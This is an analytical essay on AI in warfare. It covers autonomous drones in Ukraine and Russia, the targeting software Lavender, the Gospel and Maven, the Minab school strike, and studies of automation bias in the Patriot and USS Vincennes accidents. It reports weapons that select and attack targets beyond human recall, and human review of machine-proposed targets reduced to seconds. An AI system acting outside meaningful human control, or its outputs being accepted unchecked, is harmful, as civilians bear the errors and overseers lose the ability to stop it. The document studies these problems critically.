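The pilot still decides whether to attack, but she may not be able to make out the target. In Мартищенко's report *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Ukrainian soldier says approvingly that "you might not even see this target", while the AI detects it a kilometre away and puts a square around it. A pilot who waits until she can see the target herself keeps the choice she had before. If she accepts the square at a kilometre because jamming may cut her connection at 300 metres, she is relying on the software's label, and a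 label such as "minivan" does not identify who is inside.

Decoys complicate this further. CSIS lists as a key finding that AI helps to defeat decoys and camouflage, which fool the human eye, but it also says that inflatable tanks and dummy guns confuse recognition algorithms. Presumably both are true for a while after each new decoy appears, until developers retrain the software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes dummy targets as one of the defences an army still has as its jammers become less effective.

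### The drone searches and attacks by itself

A drone is an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the area and perhaps some types of target, and the drone selects the specific object to attack. Claims that such drones have been used in Ukraine require caution, because a drone can fly itself and still attack a target that a person selected.

Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes of more than a thousand points past Russian air defences, comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. The aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap told 24 Канал that a pilot is unlikely to be steering at the end, since Starlink doesn't work over Russia, but an operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that the final approach was mainly manual. This disagreement hardly affects the question of who selected the target, because the operator also described a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages that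 other people had written about one refinery or factory.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled close to them in trucks, and said it had hit 41 aircraft. It also said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. People had chosen the bases and the kind of target, but it is not clear from Ukraine's description whether they had also assigned each drone a specific aircraft.

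#### The V2U

The strongest evidence of a drone that selects its own targets concerns the Russian V2U, which appeared at the front in spring 2025. It has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and a 2.9 kg warhead, and can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. Beskrestnov, who has inspected recovered examples, said in mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's software in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

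Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Her reasons are that Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need, and that the drones appeared to choose targets independently. The missing radio is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone or could have called it back. It doesn't show that the drone chose its target, because a drone heading for fixed coordinates needs no radio either. The evidence for that is the computer and the drone's behaviour as interpreted by Ukrainian observers, who are not neutral. Bondar cross-checked Russian sources against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and "likely" seems about right. She adds that Russia has kept refining the V2U in combat although it has caused civilian casualties.

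CSIS's 2026 paper appears to contradict itself. It states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia closest, but later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement applies a demanding standard, under which a person gives the drone a goal and the drone plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A weapon can fall well short of that standard and still be autonomous in the sense that matters to diplomats, as a mine is.

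#### "Terminator mode"

The main Ukrainian claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested ten AI-controlled quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to SOFX, the drones flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they found and attacked targets by themselves. He said that they killed Russian soldiers and that it was a single test. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises their instructions as destroying "anything in a given area".

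The drones had lost contact with their operator, and nobody seems to have seen the deaths. In the retelling by Сизов (2026), *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, the developers' evidence is that people later found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers in the area. The area was heavily contested, so other weapons could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in London. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the test as unconfirmed.

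According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but officials at an event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with companies. The ban's scope is hard to determine, since CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon.

Some Ukrainian developers are openly working towards autonomous attacks. ZIR's makers say that it can receive a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone and carry it out without communication. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan, which starts with the guidance it already sells and adds automatic bomb release, target recognition, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that, with the first three steps combined, a pilot will need only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

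### Several drones share targets

In a swarm, drones exchange information and divide the targets among themselves. A person might choose the mission and the permitted targets without knowing which drone will attack which target. In 2025, CSIS found only small-scale swarm experiments in Ukraine, and no swarm whose drones communicated, decided and adapted together.

Russia's most ambitious plan for a drone swarm is the Grom, a large unmanned aircraft that the manufacturer Kronshtadt began promoting in 2021. It would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight, while a human operator would plan the mission and designate the targets. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and in August 2025 Russian industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to CSIS did not report any such swarm in use. Bondar argues that because Russia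 readily sends unfinished weapons into combat, the lack of sightings probably means the swarm doesn't work.

The V2U is again the partial exception. Bondar reports that V2Us have flown in coordinated groups, apparently using visual markings on the aircraft to stay together. The reported markings are mainly evidence of flying together, which is much easier than dividing targets among the drones.

### Two accounts of the present

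In its coverage of the Geneva talks in November 2026, the American public radio station WGCU reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza "are still controlled remotely by humans". Five days later, Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots*, also covering the talks, reported that humans remained in control, "albeit very remotely". Two months earlier, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, had cited "growing reports that autonomous weapons are already being deployed on the battlefield".

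The radio reports accurately describe the usual case. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems on the battlefield still have a person in the loop to a considerable degree. Even the highest estimate for the V2U, 50 a day, amounts to about 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. But "still controlled by humans" is probably not true of every drone. In March 2025 Bondar told GZERO that nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine yet, but a year later she wrote that Russia likely had.

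The word "controlled" is also ambiguous in these reports. A pilot who locked on to a truck before losing her signal controlled the choice of target but not what happened in the next thirty seconds.

### Necessity, and the power to abort

Ukraine argues that it may lose the war without more autonomy in its weapons. CSIS found this belief throughout the Ukrainian military and industry, where officials want machines to replace soldiers at the front because Russia has far more soldiers. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the problem as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics. Supporters can also argue that a jammed drone without guidance still carries its explosive and may come down anywhere, whereas a guided one at least continues towards something that a person chose.

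Critics can reply that an operator who loses the link also loses the power to abort. CSIS says operators can override the autonomous functions, but they can do so only while the link works, and armies buy terminal guidance because the link often fails. If it fails after the drone has locked onto a target, nobody can stop the attack, even if soldiers surrender or a family drives into view.

This reply can't be decisive on its own, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Its strength depends on how much can change between the last human decision and the impact. At the V2U's speed of 60 km/h, a drone takes 30 seconds to reach a target it locks on to from 500 metres, and two minutes from 2 km. A drone that searches for its own target can be beyond recall for its whole flight, which can last up to an hour.

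Necessity also supports some of these steps better than others. If a Russian jammer reaches 300 metres and a pilot can lock on from 500, she can choose the target before she loses the link, so jamming gives her no reason to let the drone choose. The argument for letting it search is stronger where wide-area jamming or terrain cuts the link long before anyone can see a target, or where there are too few pilots. Those are also the flights on which the drone has the most time to go wrong. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) said that if a drone had to fly 200 km by itself and its system failed on the way, it might endanger civilians or the troops who launched it.

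## Software that proposes targets for human approval

Some armies use software long before a drone takes off, to work out which people and buildings to attack. The best-known of these decision-support systems are Lavender and the Gospel, both Israeli, and the American Maven Smart System.

### From surveillance data to a list of people

Lavender proposes people as targets. Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister outlet Local Call. The investigation is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

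By their account, the army collected data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance. Developers trained the software on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to identify characteristics they shared. The software then looked for these characteristics in everyone else and scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" but does not name Lavender. The book's examples of useful characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

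Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Officers could enter these people's names into tracking programs. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a tracked man entered his family's home. An officer approved the strike, subject to a check on expected civilian deaths, and the air force bombed the house.

The score measures resemblance to known militants, and people can resemble militants for innocent reasons. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

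### How a lower threshold lengthens the list

In a hypothetical example, software scores a million people: 20,000 fighters and 980,000 civilians. At a threshold of 90, it lists 50% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 raises those shares to 75% and 1%, and lowering it to 70 raises them to 90% and 3%.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Length of list | Share of list that is correct | Share of newly added names that is correct |
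|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 980 | 10,980 | 91% | – |
| 80 | 15,000 | 9,800 | 24,800 | 60% | 36% |
| 70 | 18,000 | 29,400 | 47,400 | 38% | 13% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list more than four times as long, although the population contains no more fighters. The last column, which matters most to anyone approving strikes, shows that the added names are much less reliable than those already on the list. An accuracy figure measured at 90 is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the added names.

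One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough in Lavender, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, he said, the system also marked civil defence workers and police officers.

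The reported 10% error rate comes from a check the army made about two weeks into the war. Intelligence personnel manually examined a random sample of several hundred names and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. A sample of that size can estimate a list's accuracy to within a few percentage points, but only for the threshold in use at the time. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers defined affiliation as broadly, they would have counted some civilians as correct matches.

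The peak figure of 37,000 names is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *A mass assassination factory*. If 90% of the names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, or the estimate may have been too low. Otherwise, the list at its longest was less accurate than the sample.

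An article from the Lieber Institute concludes from the 10% figure that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. A tenth of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700. This is an estimate of how many people the system wrongly marked at one moment, and the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

### Twenty seconds and a fixed number of civilians

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender marked and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man the software had mistaken for a militant. According to B., the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, older brother or another man.

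At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same officer would need more than 18 years. This difference in time explains why an army that wanted to attack tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters would use such a system, and why it could not have examined them all the way it had once examined a few dozen senior commanders.

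Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that an army at war doesn't have time to investigate every junior militant and has to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

Two sources said that, in the first weeks, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. On several occasions, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

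Commanders chose to treat every junior member as a target, to bomb houses at night, to use unguided bombs for junior targets and to accept a fixed number of civilian deaths without weighing each case. Lavender didn't require any of these choices, and stricter rules would have lowered the death toll even with the same software. The software still mattered because the commanders' rules would have had far less effect on a list of a few dozen people.

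### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected militants, but not people. On 2 November 2023 the Israeli military's spokesperson acknowledged the system, said that it uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and quoted an intelligence official who claimed that it caused minimal harm to non-combatants.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the army had once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day. These figures don't measure the quality of the proposed targets. Kochavi said the army's target division employs hundreds of people. A soldier in the division told +972 Magazine that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. Another former officer said that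 a person looks at every target before the attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

In earlier wars, Israel's air force ran out of targets with military value after striking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks. In 2023 the army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, nearly 430 a day, and by mid-December the total exceeded 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The Gospel probably helped sustain this pace, but nobody outside the army knows how many of these targets it proposed. Half of the targets struck in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, a type of target it had also bombed in 2014.

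The files on these targets state how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. One source said that an order such as "Collateral Damage 5" authorised attacks on every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. Like changing Lavender's threshold, raising this number immediately makes more targets available.

### What the Israeli army denies

The Israeli military told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to decide who is a militant and that there is no kill list of the kind described. It called its systems "auxiliary tools" and said an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also said that officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each attack individually. According to The Conversation, the military told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database.

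The army itself provided the best support for the magazine's description of the technology. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Israeli media covered at the time, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff rank the results and set the threshold, and that they had used the system in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also said people make the decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that Lavender only stores records, but it does not show how carefully officers checked names in 2023.

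The evidence about how targets were checked is still mainly the anonymous officers' testimony. Fortune (2024) pointed out that nobody had verified their accounts, although +972 Magazine had shared them with the Guardian. Legal scholars have since cited the 20-second and 10% figures many times without adding new evidence. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later +972 investigation with 15 officers, includes a source's description of bombing areas tens or even hundreds of metres wide when the army knew only roughly where a target was hiding in a tunnel. This account supports the claim that the army authorised very high civilian deaths, but it comes from the same outlet and concerns a different kind of attack.

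The officers also disagree about timing. Approval to automatically adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, before or just as this approval came. Another said that the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems a few weeks later. How many people died because of an unchecked Lavender proposal depends heavily on which officer is right.

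The official denial and the officers' accounts could both be true, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks. In that case, the army had a rule requiring independent checks that its officers did not follow.

### Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, supports more of the targeting process than either Israeli system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target and generates attack plans that include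 the direction of approach and the munition. Maven thus helps with the "find", "fix" and "track" steps of the targeting cycle and with much of the "target" step.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a formal long-term programme. CSIS reports that the Army and the Marine Corps hold their own contracts or licences. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that NATO acquired a version in 2025. According to CSIS, Palantir built Maven for intelligence and targeting, and the system does not direct thousands of drones in real time.

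Commanders praise Maven and similar tools mostly for their speed. According to Chatham House (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) refers to a Pentagon ambition of up to 1,000 targets an hour.

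Such figures mean little without the number of reviewers. One person working nonstop to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while 100 people sharing the work around the clock would have almost two and a half hours for each. Many targets may also come from files that analysts prepared months or years earlier, so a fast day of strikes does not by itself prove a hasty review, although it does make the accuracy of those files important.

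Maven is also less accurate than human analysts at recognising objects, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. It identified about 60% of objects correctly, against 84% for the analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this kind of system, and newer versions may do better.

### What is known about the strikes on Iran

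The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a week, Peter Asaro, a scholar of AI and robotics and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told AFP (2026) that both countries had probably used AI to find targets, because they seemed to have hit so many after so little planning. Stanley's and Cooper's statements have since borne this out for the United States. They don't show whether Israel used AI this way, though it may well have.

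The language model inside Maven is less well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. "Target identification" could mean anything from summarising a report about a known base to proposing a new target, and the two carry very different risks.

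Published counts of the strikes are roughly consistent, at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and nearly 2,000 in the first 48. The claims about how many of these targets AI proposed are much weaker. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. This is also the usual figure for targets struck that day, so someone may have mistaken a count of strikes for a count of suggestions. Woodcock and Dorsey mention reports that Grok, a model made by the American company xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets attacked within 96 hours. The US military has published nothing that would confirm either number. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), a coalition of civil society groups made the broader claim that AI tools "enabled" the strikes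 on nearly 2,000 targets, which could be true even if people chose every target.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Many people immediately suspected that AI had mistaken the school for a military building.

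Later reporting points instead to an outdated record in the American target database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The site had once belonged to a Corps compound, but by the time of the attack it had its own walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database.

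Bloomberg pieced together the rest from officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which relays that account, Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess it, partly because of staff cuts. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company built tools to look for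 such faults.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that none of this reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Sources who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further and blamed people rather than AI. The error did originate with people, who failed to update the record. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven still affected the outcome, because it put the outdated record on a list of recommendations, and some of the staff who should have questioned the list assumed the software had already done so.

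Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that AI spreads existing errors faster and removes the delays in which someone might have noticed them. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a documentary that records on Iranian sites had gone years without review, although the agency's rules require a review every three to five years. He also said that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran. When a target list grows quickly, it has to include targets with less developed files.

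The objection is that outdated files endangered civilians long before Maven. In the mid-2010s, American target data for Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and an entirely human staff could have bombed the same school from the same record. Some targeting experts therefore want more automation. Software could compare each target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, which might well have caught the error. The two views are compatible because Maven's users mostly valued it for speeding attacks up, whereas software that checks for reasons to reject a target would slow an attack where necessary.

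A record of who reviewed the site, for how long and with what information would settle Maven's share of the blame. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it here. Its commander said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, and the Pentagon had still not published the report as of 23 October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was his opinion, and it does not establish what that person knew.

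### Whether the software is itself a weapon

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude Lavender, the Gospel and Maven because a person decides whether to attack. The draft text from the Geneva talks also excludes them, because it covers systems that act without human intervention (Reuters, 2026).

CSIS would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The American definition depends on what the operator does rather than on the hardware, yet people still apply it to drones and munitions. CSIS points out that software can now combine sensor data, assign targets to many drones and determine when to strike. If it does all this by itself, the drone only carries out the software's decision, and officials who review the drone will examine the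 wrong system. CSIS wants the United States to field such software sooner, with rules that fit it.

Under this wording, Maven as the Pentagon describes it would still not count, because people approve the targets. The change would affect systems that send drones to attack without human approval, which CSIS expects soon. But CSIS also writes that the American rules would then apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much broader test would probably include Maven and Lavender, and it is hard to see why it would exclude a program that only ranks intelligence reports.

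One good reason to keep the narrower definition is that nearly everything an army's computers do can contribute to a strike, and a category that includes maps and databases would be useless for deciding what to prohibit. Another is that a rule that a weapon must not attack without human approval has no clear application to software that cannot attack. But the narrower definition depends only on whether a person approves, so an army can satisfy it with an officer who has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence. If B. described his work accurately, Lavender effectively selected the targets and he confirmed their sex. The value of such approval depends on how well people check a machine's proposals, which researchers have tested in experiments.

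States could also regulate the software without calling it a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and guarantees are in place. This moratorium would apply to Lavender even if an officer approved each name. States have begun to discuss such systems under the UN General Assembly, separately from the Geneva talks. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that experts described Maven and other decision-support tools at a three-day meeting there in 2026, which the United States did not attend.

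## How well people check a machine's targets

An officer who approves everything a machine proposes adds only delay. Her approval is useful if she rejects a good share of the wrong targets without rejecting many correct ones. Whether she can do that depends on how much time she has, whether she has evidence that did not come from the machine, what her training taught her to look for, what else she has to do at the same time, and whether her superiors will accept a refusal. A veto depends on the same things and is also weaker because the weapon fires anyway if the supervisor is distracted.

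### A thousand proposed targets

In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. One team of reviewers has evidence the software did not use, such as recent drone video. It spends 30 minutes on each case, catches 80 of the errors and wrongly rejects 45 correct targets. A second team sees only the software's own evidence. It spends 20 seconds on each case, catches 10 errors and rejects no correct targets.

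| Review | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Software's evidence, 20 seconds each | 90 | 900 | 9.1% | 5.6 |
| Independent evidence, 30 minutes each | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 500 |

The quick review barely improves on no review, though an army that used it could truthfully say that a person had approved every target. One officer could finish it in a day. The thorough review would take about 63 people an eight-hour day, or roughly seven extra hours of work for each additional error caught. The extra work seems worthwhile if the error is targeting a family's house, but a commander in a hurry will also consider the 45 sound targets she has lost.

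Giving the second team half an hour would not help much if it only looked at the same phone records. The officers who reportedly had 20 seconds to check each name from Lavender lacked both time and evidence, so giving them only one would have left much of the problem in place.

Even good reviewers will approve many wrong targets if the list contains enough errors. If half of the 1,000 targets were wrong, and the first team still caught 80% of the errors and rejected 5% of the sound targets, about 17% of the targets it approved would be wrong.

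### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In two incidents they shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first. Late on 22 March, a Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait began to descend. A Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

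The computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were based on the many types available worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

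The crew queried the aircraft again, but this mostly repeated evidence the computer had already used, since it had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because of a missing IFF reply. The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

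Three groups of people could each have stopped the second accident, on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other groups "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch. The published summary did not explain why all three mistook a plane for a much faster missile, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would have been.

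John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied both accidents at the request of an Army general who worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he attributes the crews' behaviour partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. He places most of the responsibility on earlier failures. Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include these warnings. Operators became supervisors as engineers automated more of the system, yet the Army kept teaching them routine drills and placing inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic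 missiles had also eroded some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

Hawley says the crew in the Tornado incident had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British board says they had a minute. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, so its figure is probably more accurate, although the two times may be measured from different moments.

American Patriot units fired on 11 objects in the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Real targets were even scarcer than the rocket launchers among civilian vehicles in the earlier example. Crews had been trained to expect missiles, but almost everything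 on their screens was friendly aircraft.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The important data from the ship's Aegis system were correct. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the system's data tapes with what the crew reported.

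| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending an IFF code of the type civilian aircraft use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | Climbing through 6,000 feet, with the same code | Reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 4 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
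| 5 | 20 miles away and still climbing | Repeated the warnings; the captain held fire |
| 6 | Climbing from about 11,000 to 12,000 feet | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 7 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit it |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and Aegis itself never attached it to the airliner. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console, but he left his IFF query pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. This was partly a design fault, since he had to move the query by hand.

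The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the consoles showed it climbing. The investigators suggested that the operator had confused altitude with range, or that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Navy medical experts called the second possibility "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

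The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Throughout that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his guns jammed and the ship heeling in a hard turn at 30 knots. His large screens could not display altitude in real time.

General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He reasoned that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. If Crowe was right, accurate information would not have saved the airliner, because the crew assumed the aircraft was hostile until shown otherwise. The investigation partly supports Crist. It calls altitude one of the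 most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and concludes that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his own system.

The US military was investigating itself, without access to the wreckage or the flight recorder, and it blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. But its findings on altitude are credible because they contradict its own crew. They also make automation bias a poor explanation for this accident, since the crew trusted one another over the machine.

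### Experiments and field tests

Accident inquiries can't establish how often people trust a machine too much, because no inquiry is held when a crew catches an error. Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a preregistered experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave participants an identification task in a national-security setting, and varied whether a decision aid was human or AI and whether they described it as highly competent or less so.

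People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The task's difficulty and the description of the aid's competence also affected the results, so what an army or a manufacturer tells crews about a system before they use it probably matters.

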